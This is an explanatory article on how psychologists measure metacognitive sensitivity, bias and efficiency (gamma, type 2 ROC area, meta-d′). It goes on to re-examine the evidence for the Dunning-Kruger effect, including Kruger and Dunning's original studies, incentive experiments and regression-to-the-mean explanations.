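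The curve is based on what would happen if Ben accepted only answers whose rating reached some cut-off. At a cut-off of 70%, he accepts 50% of his right answers and 25% of his wrong ones. At 60%, he accepts everything. The curve plots the accepted share of right answers (vertical axis) against the accepted share of wrong ones (horizontal axis), so it runs from (0, 0) through (0.25, 0.5) to (1, 1). The area under it consists of a triangle with an area of 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625 and a trapezium with an area of 0.75 × (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.5625, which add up to 0.625.

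When Anna lowers her cut-off from 90% to 70%, she accepts all six right answers before any wrong one. Her curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top, so the area under it is 1. If someone's ratings were unrelated to whether their answers were right, their curve would on average follow the diagonal, and the area would be 0.5.

Higham and Higham show that, without ties, gamma equals twice this area, minus 1, so they propose calculating gamma from the area. This lowers Ben's gamma from 0.5 to 0.25. They tested the proposal on simulated people whose true gamma they knew, in 36 set-ups with 100,000 people each. The old formula generally gave values that were too high. The new one generally gave values that were too low, because joining the points with straight lines misses some of the area under a curve. But the new formula was closer to the true gamma in 31 of the 36 set-ups.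 Most of the exceptions involved people who gave high ratings freely.

### The general level of the ratings

*Metacognitive bias* is a person's general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. McIntosh and colleagues calculate it by averaging the mean confidence for right answers with the mean confidence for wrong answers. This gives (80 + 40)/2 = 60% for Anna and (65 + 62.5)/2 = 63.75% for Ben. Fleming and Lau instead take the mean of all ratings, which would give 64% for both people.

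The two means are averaged because people with more right answers give more high ratings. If Anna had got nine right, with the same averages of 80% when right and 40% when wrong, her mean confidence would have risen from 64% to 76%. Her bias would still have been 60%, because her way of using the scale would not have changed. Her overconfidence of 4 points, however, would have become underconfidence of 14 points.

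So bias and overconfidence can easily differ. Overconfidence is measured by comparing confidence with success, and its correct value is zero. Bias is calculated from the confidence ratings alone, so a bias of 60% is neither good nor bad in itself. Unlike overconfidence, bias can be calculated even from a verbal scale.

Bias depends partly on sensitivity, though. It equals mean confidence minus (*p* − 0.5) times the gap in mean confidence between right and wrong answers. Anna and Ben have the same mean confidence and the same score, and her bias is lower than his only because her gap is wider. Her lower bias is therefore not evidence that she is more modest than he is.

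### Why better performers look more perceptive

The gap, gamma and the area under the curve all measure metacognitive sensitivity, and all tend to be higher for people who are better at the task, partly because these people make fewer lucky guesses. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, imagine two students taking a test of ten questions with four options each. One knows two answers and the other knows six, and both know exactly which ones they know. The first guesses eight times and gets about two right, while the second guesses four times and gets about one right. These lucky guesses are right answers with low ratings, so they count as failures of insight. On average, the first student's gamma is 0.6 and the second's is 0.9.

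The first student is less able to say which answers are right, since nobody can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, but she knows the limits of her knowledge as well as the second student does. Vuorre and Metcalfe found that better performers had higher sensitivity in six sets of multiple-choice mathematics tests, and that simulated guessing could account for the link. They add that guesses push calibration towards underconfidence, whereas the Dunning-Kruger pattern would suggest overconfidence in weak students.

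When they removed guessing from their simulation, gamma no longer depended on knowledge. This result follows from their assumption that people are always right when they know the answer. That assumption suits recalling facts better than long calculations, where someone who knows the method can still make a mistake.

### Signal detection theory

We need to know how much insight a given level of performance allows before we can judge whether a weak performer's insight is poor or only limited by weak performance. For tasks with two options, we can calculate this using *signal detection theory*.

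When a person has to decide which of two squares contains more dots, the theory assumes that each look produces one quantity of evidence, positive if the right-hand square seems fuller and negative if the left-hand one does. Perception is noisy, so the same picture produces different values on different occasions. Over many trials the values form two bell curves of equal width, one for trials on which the right-hand square has more dots and one for trials on which the left-hand square does. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"). When *d′* is zero, the curves coincide and the person can only guess.

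We can't observe the evidence, but we can estimate *d′* from the answers. Let the hit rate be how often the person answers "right-hand" when that is correct, and the false alarm rate how often they give this answer when it is wrong. Then

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has this proportion below it. Someone with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% has a *d′* of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. Someone who favours the right-hand square might have rates of 90% and 34%. They get 78% of trials right instead of 80%, but their *d′* is also about 1.7. In this way the theory separates the ability to see a difference from a preference for one answer.

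The model also predicts confidence. Wrong answers occur when noise pushes the evidence to the wrong side of zero, and the evidence rarely ends up far past zero. A person who based their confidence on the evidence's distance from zero would therefore tend to be less sure when wrong. Such a person is a metacognitively ideal observer, because their confidence uses all the information that their answer used. The table shows the largest area under the type 2 ROC curve that this observer can achieve under the model, assuming that they have no preference for either side.

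| *d′* | Right answers | Area for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |

Even when people judge their own answers as well as possible, their confidence ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones better as they improve at the task. A low scorer with an area under the ROC curve of 0.58 may therefore be judging their answers as well as their skill at the task allows.

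Some researchers have applied the *d′* formula directly to confidence, counting high ratings for right answers as hits and high ratings for wrong answers as false alarms. Fleming and Lau advise against this because the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. If the evidence for the two options is distributed that way, the evidence behind right and wrong answers cannot be.

### From meta-*d′* to efficiency

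Fleming and Lau recommend a better way of using signal detection theory, developed by Maniscalco and Lau. Their measure, *meta-d′*, is the *d′* an ideal observer would need for their confidence ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as this person's do. It measures metacognitive sensitivity in the same units as performance, so the two can be compared. The ratio meta-*d′*/*d′* is called *metacognitive efficiency*.

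Suppose Elsa gets 84% right, which corresponds to a *d′* of 2, but the area under her type 2 curve is only 0.66. An ideal observer with a *d′* of 1 would have the same area, so Elsa's meta-*d′* is about 1, half her *d′*, and her efficiency is about 0.5. (In practice, software fits the whole curve instead of just its area.) Finn gets 69% right and also has an area of 0.66. His meta-*d′* and *d′* are both 1, so his efficiency is 1. Elsa and Finn are equally good at spotting their errors, but Elsa uses only about half of her evidence to do it, while Finn uses all of his.

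According to Fleming and Lau, an efficiency of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when people judge their confidence. Rahnev warns against assuming this, because efficiency also falls if someone's idea of what counts as "80% sure" drifts during the session, even if they lose no evidence. Meta-*d′* can't distinguish these two causes. Efficiency can exceed 1 when people get further information after answering, for example by noticing a slip just after pressing the button.

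Efficiency becomes unstable when *d′* is near zero because small errors in a small denominator have large effects. Suppose a person's true *d′* and meta-*d′* are both 0.2. If *d′* is estimated as 0.1 and meta-*d′* as 0.3, efficiency is 3. If the estimates are 0.3 and −0.1, it is −0.33. For someone whose true values are both 2, errors of the same size would give 1.11 and 0.81.

Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found such values in the Confidence Database, a public collection of studies with confidence ratings. Even among participants with at least 400 trials and a *d′* above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative efficiency and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the figures were 4% and 10%. This is a problem for research on the Dunning-Kruger effect because the people whose insight is disputed often perform closest to chance.

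Fleming and Lau suggest taking the logarithm of the ratio or subtracting *d′* from meta-*d′* instead of dividing, but neither works very well. Guggenmos found that logarithms produce a lopsided distribution with a long tail of low values. Subtraction penalises skill. Someone who picks ratings at random has a meta-*d′* of zero, so the difference is −0.5 if their *d′* is 0.5 and −2 if their *d′* is 2. Guggenmos recommends setting negative ratios to 0 and those above 1.6 to 1.6. This limits the extreme values, but those people's true efficiency remains unknown.

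### Why ordinary tests do not fit the model

If Anna and Ben's test had two options per question, 60% right would correspond to a *d′* of about 0.5 and an ideal area of 0.58. Ben's area is 0.625 and Anna's is 1, both above the ideal. With only ten answers, luck could explain much of the difference. But someone like Anna could still exceed the ideal on a longer test, because ordinary tests don't meet the assumptions behind it.

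Standard meta-*d′* assumes, among other things, that each question has two options. Arithmetic problems usually call for an open answer, and reasoning tests often offer four or more choices. The gap, phi, gamma and the area under the type 2 curve can all be calculated for such tests, but standard meta-*d′* can't. Open answers remove nearly all lucky guesses, which makes the simple measures fairer to weak students, but they rule out the usual correction for performance. Two-option questions allow that correction, but students are more likely to guess the right answer than with any other format.

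Ordinary tests also mix easy and hard questions on purpose, which can make people look exceptionally good at judging their own answers when they have only noticed which questions were hard. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, consider a test in which half the items are impossible and half are trivial. Everyone gets about 75% right and can give low ratings to the impossible items and high ratings to the trivial ones. The area under the type 2 curve is then 0.83, compared with 0.71 for an ideal observer who gets 75% right on items of equal difficulty.

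The effect is smaller when the items differ less in difficulty. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed data from 31 people who judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast, while the computer kept adjusting the contrast. Average efficiency was about 0.18 higher when they included all levels of contrast than when they included only each person's most frequent one. They recommend using items of one difficulty or analysing each difficulty separately, but a school test with 20 different problems allows neither.

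The model also assumes that errors come from weak evidence. Someone who adds fractions by a wrong rule may have what seems to them strong evidence for a wrong answer, and the model cannot represent this case.

Adapting a reasoning test to fit the model takes work. McIntosh and colleagues started with 80 pattern puzzles, each with four possible answers. They kept 30 of middling difficulty that required people to consider two features of the shapes, such as colour and size, and cut the options to two. They then made variants with different shapes, transforming the original layout in some, until they had 90 puzzles for people to solve and rate, plus 48 to measure skill separately. The resulting test suits signal detection theory much better than an ordinary reasoning test does, but it is less like the tests people usually take.

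### How well the measures work

Rahnev compared 17 measures using six large datasets from the Confidence Database, all from visual tasks with two options. To check that the measures reflect metacognition, Rahnev altered some of the ratings, lowering them by one point for right answers and raising them by one point for wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, altering the ratings on 2% of trials lowered the average meta-*d′* from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72.

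The measures differed much more in how far they changed when the task became easier. The table gives the average change for seven of them as Cohen's *d*, a difference in standard deviations. The last column shows the change when the same people's ratings are shifted upwards. Ideally, both changes would be zero.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between right and wrong | 1.81 | 0.54 |
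| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| Area under the type 2 curve | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-*d′* | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Meta-*d′* − *d′* | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Meta-*d′*/*d′* | −0.18 | 0.27 |

The first five measures rise so steeply with performance that comparing strong and weak students on any of them is close to comparing their scores. Dividing by *d′* removes most of this dependence, and subtracting it removes less. Guggenmos found the same order in a broader set of tasks, with efficiency falling slightly as performance rose. Such a fall would make low scorers look a little more efficient than they are. In Guggenmos' simulations, however, efficiency dropped towards zero when performance was very close to chance, which would make the very weakest students look less efficient.

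Fleming and Lau recommend the area under the type 2 curve because in theory it doesn't depend on how high people set their ratings, but Rahnev found that the level of the ratings had a medium-sized effect on it (last column). To shift the ratings, Rahnev merged either the two lowest or the two highest points of each scale, so some of the effect may come from which distinctions the merging removed. But people who crowd their ratings into one end of a scale lose distinctions too.

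Two newer measures, *meta-noise* and *meta-uncertainty*, are based on explicit models of errors in confidence. Both depend on performance about as little as efficiency (meta-*d′*/*d′*) does, but meta-uncertainty is much less precise. Rahnev concludes that meta-*d′*/*d′* is still a good default and that researchers should check their results with a second measure.

These calculations need many more answers than a normal test provides. When Rahnev split people's data into two sets of 50 trials, the scores from the two sets correlated at only 0.42 on average. With two sets of 100, the average correlation was 0.86, and all 17 measures were above 0.83. With two sets of 400, the average was 0.97. Rahnev therefore recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for research on differences between people.

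Results from different days agreed far less well. Among 70 people tested on six days, the reliability of efficiency from one day to another was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was the most reliable measure, at 0.75 with 400 trials. This is a weaker reason to use it than it seems, because the gap depends on performance, which is itself stable (0.84 for *d′*). Efficiency may be unreliable partly because it removes the effect of performance, the most stable component.

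Low scorers need even more trials. In Guggenmos' simulations with 400 to 600 trials, the correlation between two measurements of efficiency was about 0.8 for people who got 80% right and about 0.4 for those who got 60% right, who would need around 1,000 trials to reach 0.6. Guggenmos also found that efficiency was more reliable in studies where people gave their answer and confidence together (0.83) than in those where they rated their confidence afterwards (0.51). This supports combining the two, but the comparison is between different studies, and Double and Birney found that combining them made people worse at judging dots.

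A quantitative test with 20 or 30 questions therefore can't measure one student's efficiency.

| Measure | What it answers | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Is average confidence higher than the success rate? | 4 points | 4 points |
| Metacognitive bias | How high are the ratings, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers? | 60% | 63.75% |
| Calibration curve | How often is the person right at each level of confidence? | Too few answers | Too few answers |
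| Brier score | How far are the stated probabilities from the outcomes? | 0.102 | 0.232 |
| Gap | How much does confidence drop when the answer is wrong? | 40 points | 2.5 points |
| Gamma | When a right and a wrong answer have different ratings, how consistently is the right one higher? | 1 | 0.5 |
| Area under the type 2 curve | How likely is a right answer to outrank a wrong one, counting ties as half? | 1 | 0.625 |
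| Meta-*d′* | How good at the task would an ideal observer have to be to separate right from wrong this well? | Too few answers | Too few answers |
| Efficiency, meta-*d′*/*d′* | How does that compare with the person's actual performance? | Too few answers | Too few answers |

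## What did Kruger and Dunning find in 1999?

Kruger and Dunning used hardly any of these measures. They gave Cornell undergraduates a test, asked them how well they thought they had done overall, and compared their estimates with their scores. They asked about individual answers only in the last of their four studies, where students said whether they thought each answer was right but did not rate their confidence in it.

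### Jokes, logic and grammar

In the first study, 65 students rated how funny they found 30 jokes. Eight professional comedians had rated the same jokes, but Kruger and Dunning excluded one comedian whose ratings did not agree with the others'. A student's score was the correlation between their ratings and those of the other seven comedians. The students then stated, as a percentile, how their "ability to recognize what's funny" compared with that of the average Cornell student.

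A student with unusual taste will score badly on this test without lacking any knowledge, and has no reason to expect a bad score. Kruger and Dunning recognised this problem and used tests with definite answers in their next three studies. In the second study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the American law school admission test. In the third, 84 students read 20 sentences, each with a part underlined, and decided whether to keep that part or replace it with one of four rewordings. In the fourth, 140 students attempted ten logic problems about cards. In all three, the students estimated their percentile for general ability in the subject, their percentile on the test, and the number of questions they had got right.

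| Test | Quarter (students) | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile, ability | Estimated percentile, test | Estimated right answers | Actual right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Bottom (16) | 12 | 58 | – | – | – |
| Logic | Bottom (11) | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 of 20 | 9.6 |
| Logic | Top (13) | 86 | 74 | 68 | 14.0 of 20 | 16.9 |
| Grammar | Bottom (17) | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 of 20 | 9.2 |
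| Grammar | Top (19) | 89 | 72 | 70 | 16.9 of 20 | 16.4 |
| Cards | Bottom (37) | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 of 10 | 0.3 |
| Cards | Top (28) | 90 | 76 | 79 | 8.9 of 10 | 10 |

The top quarter also placed themselves too low on humour. Students in the bottom quarter overestimated their ability by about 50 percentile points on average, and the other students by just over 6.

The best-known figures come from the abstract, where Kruger and Dunning write that the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. The 62 matches the plain average of the four ability estimates (58, 68, 67 and 55), so it describes how good these students thought they were at humour, grammar or logic in general, not how well they thought they had done on the test. Only the three estimates of test performance concern the answers the students had just given. These average 59, so the difference is small.

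The errors look smaller in raw scores than in percentiles, which magnify them because the scores were close together. The bottom quarter overestimated their number of right answers by 4.6 out of 20 in logic and 3.7 in grammar. In logic, the top quarter's average was only 7.3 questions above the bottom quarter's but 74 percentile places higher, so each question made a difference of about ten places. Overestimating your score by four or five questions is enough to put you nearly 50 places too high. The card problems are the exception, since the bottom quarter thought they had solved more than half but had solved almost none.

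In logic, none of the students' three estimates correlated significantly with their actual performance. The bottom quarter expected 14.2 right answers and the top quarter 14.0. In grammar, students had a reasonable idea of how many answers they had got right (a correlation of 0.54) but very little idea of their rank (0.19).

### The argument from shared knowledge

Kruger and Dunning's paper opens with McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks in 1995 with lemon juice on his face, apparently believing it made him invisible to cameras. This false belief led to his mistake and kept him from noticing it. The dual-burden account applies the same idea to tests. If judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one, people who lack that knowledge make errors, take them for right answers and think they did well.

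Low scorers would overestimate themselves more even if everyone were equally good at noticing errors. For example, if everyone missed half of their errors and never doubted a right answer, someone with four right answers on a 20-question test would miss eight of their 16 errors and believe they had 12 right. Someone with 16 right answers would miss two of their four errors and believe they had 18 right. The low scorer would overestimate by eight and the high scorer by two.

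The claim that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it is most plausible for tasks that depend on knowing a rule. Someone who has never learned that a verb agrees with its subject will see nothing wrong with "the list of names are long", however often they reread it. Logic problems are similar if checking an answer only means repeating the inference that led to it. The claim fails when people can judge a result by other means, as Dunning can judge his golf shots by seeing where the ball goes.

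Mathematical tasks differ in how much checking an answer depends on the skill needed to produce it. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on self-assessment, illustrates the overlap between doing and checking with students factoring quadratic equations. This example is doubtful, because a student who has factored *x*² + 5*x* + 6 into (*x* + 2)(*x* + 3) can check the answer by multiplying out the brackets, which is easier than finding the factors. Similarly, anyone who has solved an equation can put the solution back into it. Many word problems offer no such check, because a student can set up the wrong equation and solve it correctly.

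People can also know enough to judge their performance but not use that knowledge at the time. The Psychologist describes a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, of whom 36 failed. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed before they saw a video of themselves, compared with 17 afterwards. Those who changed their minds evidently knew enough to recognise a failed attempt, and had perhaps been too busy to watch themselves. Missing knowledge is a more likely explanation for the 19 who still did not realise they had failed.

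### Grading other people's tests

If low scorers cannot recognise right answers, they should also have trouble judging other people's answers. This prediction is useful because people would not overrate a stranger's grammar test out of vanity. Four to six weeks after the grammar study, Kruger and Dunning invited back the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters, and all 36 came. Each student received five tests taken by other students and estimated how many answers on each were right. Kruger and Dunning chose the five tests to match the average and spread of the whole group's scores.

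The bottom quarter graded less accurately. Their grades correlated with the true scores at 0.37 on average, compared with 0.66 for the top quarter. The bottom quarter's errors totaled 17.4 questions over the five tests, and the top quarter's totaled 9.2.

All the students then looked at their own tests again and repeated their self-estimates. The bottom quarter did not lower theirs even though they had just seen better work, perhaps because they could not tell that it was better. When a stronger student's answer differed from their own, they may well have counted it as a mistake. The top quarter raised their percentile estimates but not their estimates of how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning conclude that top scorers had judged their own answers fairly well but had wrongly assumed that other people found the test as easy as they did.

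The grading results support the claim that judging grammar takes knowledge of grammar. They aren't evidence of any further weakness in the low scorers, because grading someone's grammar test is much like taking the test again, so anyone who does badly on the test should also grade badly.

### The card problems and the lesson

In the fourth study, Kruger and Dunning came closest to asking for a confidence rating after each answer. The ten problems were versions of the *Wason selection task*, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. In the example they give, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The participant has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule.

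The answer is A and 4. An even number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 4. Nothing behind the 7 could break the rule, though it is a tempting choice, because the rule does not say that only vowels go with odd numbers. The B doesn't matter either. Each card can be turned or left, which makes 16 possible selections, and Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) built a model to explain how often people choose each one.

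The task suits the dual-burden account well. Someone who thinks that testing a rule means looking for cases that fit it will choose A and 7, and will make the same kind of mistake on the next problem. If they check their answers using the same idea, they will think all of them are right. This would explain how 37 students could average 0.3 right answers out of ten and believe they had 5.5.

After the test, the 140 students estimated their ability, their percentile and their number of right answers. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of them a training packet on how to test rules of this kind, while the other half did an unrelated task. Both took about ten minutes. Afterward, all the students marked each of their own test answers as right or wrong, then repeated their three estimates.

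Students who received the training marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 6.3 for the others. In the bottom quarter, the averages were 9.3 and 3.5. The table shows how the bottom quarter's estimates changed.

| Bottom quarter | Trained (19), before | Trained, after | Untrained (18), before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated percentile, ability | 55 | 44 | 55 | No significant change |
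| Estimated percentile, test | 51 | 32 | 55 | No significant change |
| Estimated right answers | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The trained students now knew almost exactly how few problems they had solved correctly. They still put their test score at the 32nd percentile when it was near the 13th, probably because they didn't know how other people had done. They also put their ability at the 44th percentile. Kruger and Dunning count this as an overestimate too, but that is less clear, since the students had just learned how to solve the problems. Kruger and Dunning did not give them a new test, so nobody knows what their percentile would have been after the training.

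This is strong evidence that on these problems, the bottom quarter didn't see their errors because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. If they had known they had failed but been unwilling to admit it, a lesson in logic should not have led them to admit to nine wrong answers out of ten. The training also didn't simply make everyone more modest, because trained students in the top quarter raised their estimated test percentile from 78 to 87.

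Kruger and Dunning also argue that the experiment counts against regression to the mean as an explanation, because regression does not predict that teaching people logic after a test will change their estimates of their scores. They are right about what regression predicts, but the training packet worked rather like an answer key. Anyone who misjudged their score will correct the estimate when given the key, whatever caused the error. So the experiment shows that knowledge can remove an overestimate, but not that overestimates usually come from a special lack of insight among low scorers. It also can't separate the effect of learning the method from the effect of learning that the problems contained a trap. A third group, warned about the trap but not taught how to avoid it, would have helped separate the two.

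The marking task is also a poor measure of metacognitive sensitivity in the students it was meant to compare. If two students mark all ten of their answers as right, one in the top quarter, where everybody had a perfect score, gets ten out of ten for marking, while one with no right answers gets zero. Both made the same judgement about every answer, and neither had a mixture of right and wrong answers to tell apart. In the bottom quarter, the marking score was nearly the same as the number of answers a student believed to be wrong. The untrained students' score of 3.5 means that they marked about 6.5 answers as right, which agrees with their final estimate of 6.3. A student who marked every answer as wrong would have scored about 9.7, slightly better than the trained students.

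This also weakens Kruger and Dunning's evidence that poor marking was the link between low scores and inflated estimates. They report that among the 70 untrained students, those who marked their own tests less accurately gave more inflated estimates, even after allowing for their scores. But if two students have no right answers, and one believes that three are right while the other believes that eight are, the second will overestimate more and mark less accurately, because both measures count the same false beliefs. Krueger and Mueller, in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), ran a replication and found no evidence that any of several candidate variables formed such a link.

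### Examinations, debates and a gun club

Critics could still say that the students had little reason to care about a psychologist's test. In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, therefore looked at performances that mattered to people.

In a 2008 study, Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 124 students to estimate their results right after an examination in a psychology course. The bottom quarter thought they had scored 30.4 points out of 40 on average, but they had scored 22.2. They placed themselves at the 61st percentile and were at the 15th. The top quarter guessed 32.9 points and scored 34.8. Correcting for the unreliability of examination scores reduced the bottom quarter's errors only a little.

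At a debating tournament, 58 participants estimated their results after each round, before the organisers released any. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had actually won 22%, while the top quarter thought they had won 95% but had actually won 77%. Even the best debaters were too optimistic about winning, though they judged their speaking scores accurately. To estimate whether they won, debaters have to guess what the judge thought of both teams, which is hard even for those who know how to argue well.

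Feedback may not correct the self-assessments of poor performers, even though real tasks give people years of it. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite a study of a semester-long class in which the good students became better at predicting their exam results and the weakest did not, but they leave open why.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

Low scorers may know roughly how they did but give a more flattering answer. If so, paying them for accuracy should lower their estimates. Ehrlinger and colleagues tested this at a trap and skeet shooting competition, where 46 people took a ten-question test on gun safety. Most owned a gun, and the group averaged 34.5 years' experience with firearms. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 25%, a pure guess among four options, to 100%. Everyone received $5, and some could earn another $5 if their average confidence came within 5% of their score.

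Average confidence was 28 percentage points higher than the proportion of right answers, and the bottom quarter were significantly overconfident. Payment did not reduce overconfidence. If anything, it made low scorers more overconfident, though for the confidence ratings this difference was not quite significant. The payment rewarded people only for getting their average confidence right, so someone who gave every answer the same rating, as Ben did on his first test, could have earned it without telling right answers from wrong ones.

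In another experiment, Ehrlinger and colleagues gave 57 undergraduates a 20-question logic test, then offered some of them $100 for stating exactly how many answers they had got right. The experimenter showed them the banknotes. Nobody won the $100, and only two came close enough to win a smaller prize. The offer did not significantly improve the estimates of low scorers or anyone else. In a third experiment, some of the 42 undergraduates expected to explain their answers to a professor in a recorded interview. They became somewhat more confident, and low scorers in particular placed themselves even higher among their peers. Preparing to defend an answer may lead people to think of reasons in its favour.

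These samples were small. The bottom quarter at the gun club was about eight people, split between those who could earn the bonus and those who couldn't, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. But three experiments showed no sign of improvement, so low scorers probably weren't mainly hiding what they knew.

Payment works less well as a test of self-deception, because it gives people a reason to report what they believe even if they have already talked themselves into a flattering belief. In *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015) had people complete a task about visual puns, then changed how personally relevant the task seemed before asking them to estimate how they had done. Low scorers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant. The change came too late to affect anyone's skill or answers, so lack of skill cannot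 be the whole explanation. Kruger and Dunning had already listed motives among the other reasons why people overrate themselves in their 1999 paper.

### Misjudging oneself or misjudging others

A student can rank herself too high because she overestimates her own score or because she underestimates everyone else's. The dual-burden account is about the first error. Ehrlinger and colleagues combined their examination data with the 1999 studies of logic, grammar and the card problems to find out which error matters more. In all four datasets, students had estimated their own score, the average score and their percentile.

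They first calculated how people's percentile estimates depended on what they believed their own score and the average score to be. On average, a student who believed her own score was one percentage point higher placed herself 1.00 percentile points higher, and one who believed the average was a point higher placed herself 0.56 points lower. They then replaced the estimated scores with the true ones. For example, a student might think she got 80% right and the average was 60%, and place herself at the 75th percentile. If she really got 50%, correcting her own score lowers her estimate by 30 × 1.00 points, to the 45th percentile. If the true average was 70%, correcting only the average lowers her original estimate by 10 × 0.56 points, to about the 69th.

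| Percentile on the test | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| As the students estimated it | 58 | 74 |
| With their own score corrected | 28 | 79 |
| With the average score corrected | 63 | 80 |
| Actual | 13 | 88 |

For the bottom quarter, correcting their estimate of their own score removes much of the error in where they place themselves. Correcting their estimate of the average score makes the error slightly worse, because they had overestimated how well other people did. For the top quarter, both corrections help about equally. Ehrlinger and colleagues conclude that low scorers place themselves too high because they misjudge their own performance.

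The card problems account for a good part of this result. On that test, the bottom quarter thought that more than half of their answers were right when almost none were, so correcting their own scores lowers their estimate from the 53rd percentile to the 12th. On the other three tests, the same correction lowers the average estimate only from the 61st percentile to the 39th, which removes less than half of the error, since the true figure is about 12. Correcting both scores would leave these students at about the 43rd percentile, even though they scored 16 to 21 percentage points below average.

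The calculation assumes that people who learned their true score would give it the same weight they had given their guess. This wasn't tested, because the students were never told their scores. If the calculation is roughly right, most of the bottom quarter's error on ordinary tests comes from something other than mistakes about the two scores. *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence* (Dunning, Johnson and colleagues, 2003) suggests that it may come from people's existing beliefs about their skill. People judge a performance partly by these beliefs, which often have little to do with how well they perform. A student who has always thought of herself as logical may rank herself in the upper half however well or badly she does on the test.

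## Can the pattern arise without any lack of self-knowledge?

Suppose everyone who takes a test estimates that they scored at the 65th percentile, regardless of how they did. The bottom quarter's average percentile is 12.5, so they overestimate themselves by 52.5 points on average. The top quarter's is 87.5, so they underestimate themselves by 22.5. This is the Dunning-Kruger pattern, but the low scorers don't lack any self-knowledge that the high scorers have, because nobody in the group knows anything about their own standing.

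In practice, estimates usually rise a little with performance. The table also includes a class whose estimates rise two points for every ten points of actual percentile.

| Quarter | Actual percentile | Error if everyone claims 65 | Estimate if it rises slightly | Error if it rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | +52.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | +27.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | +2.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
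| Top | 87.5 | −22.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

The class with slightly rising estimates closely resembles the students in the four datasets that Ehrlinger and colleagues combined. In those datasets, the bottom quarter's estimates averaged 58 and the top quarter's averaged 74. The match proves little, because choosing a line's height and slope is enough to make it pass through two points. But it means that these averages give no reason to think low scorers judge themselves by a worse method than everyone else.

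The *noise-plus-bias account*, which Burson, Larrick and Klayman put forward in 2006, holds that everyone estimates their standing imprecisely and, on average, too favourably. Psychologists call this favourable bias the *better-than-average effect*. Magnus and Peresetsky (2021), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, cite a survey in which 94% of college professors thought they performed above average, and another in which 42% of engineers put their own work in the top 5%.

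The bias explains why the bottom quarter's errors are larger than the top quarter's. If everyone claimed the 50th percentile, both quarters would be wrong by 37.5 points on average. Raising all the estimates by 15 points increases the bottom quarter's error to 52.5 points and reduces the top quarter's to 22.5.

### Subtracting the score from the estimate

The estimation error is the self-estimate *Y* minus the score *X*. Since the score is part of the error, arithmetic links the two:

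cov(*X*, *Y* − *X*) = cov(*X*, *Y*) − var(*X*)

The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to rise together, and the variance of the scores measures how spread out they are. The error falls as the score rises whenever cov(*X*, *Y*) is smaller than var(*X*), so the pattern appears whenever people who score ten points higher give estimates that are less than ten points higher on average.

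Suppose the scores and estimates have the same standard deviation, *s*, and correlate at *r*. Then cov(*X*, *Y*) is *rs*², so the right-hand side is −(1 − *r*)*s*². The variance of the error is *s*² + *s*² − 2*rs*², or 2(1 − *r*)*s*². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between score and error:

−(1 − *r*)*s*² / (*s* × *s*√(2(1 − *r*))) = −√((1 − *r*)/2)

When estimates and scores have equal spreads, the correlation between score and error (estimate minus score) is −0.71 if the estimates are uncorrelated with the scores, −0.59 if they correlate at 0.3, and still −0.22 if they correlate at 0.9. A correlation of −0.59 between score and error is then equivalent to *r* = 0.3 between estimates and scores, so it isn't additional evidence that unskilled people are unaware of their lack of skill.

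Statisticians call the underlying phenomenon *regression to the mean*. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, illustrate this with height and weight. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 will not all be among the 25 lightest, so on average they rank higher for weight than for height. The imperfect correlation alone produces this difference, so it is not evidence that something makes short people overweight for their height.

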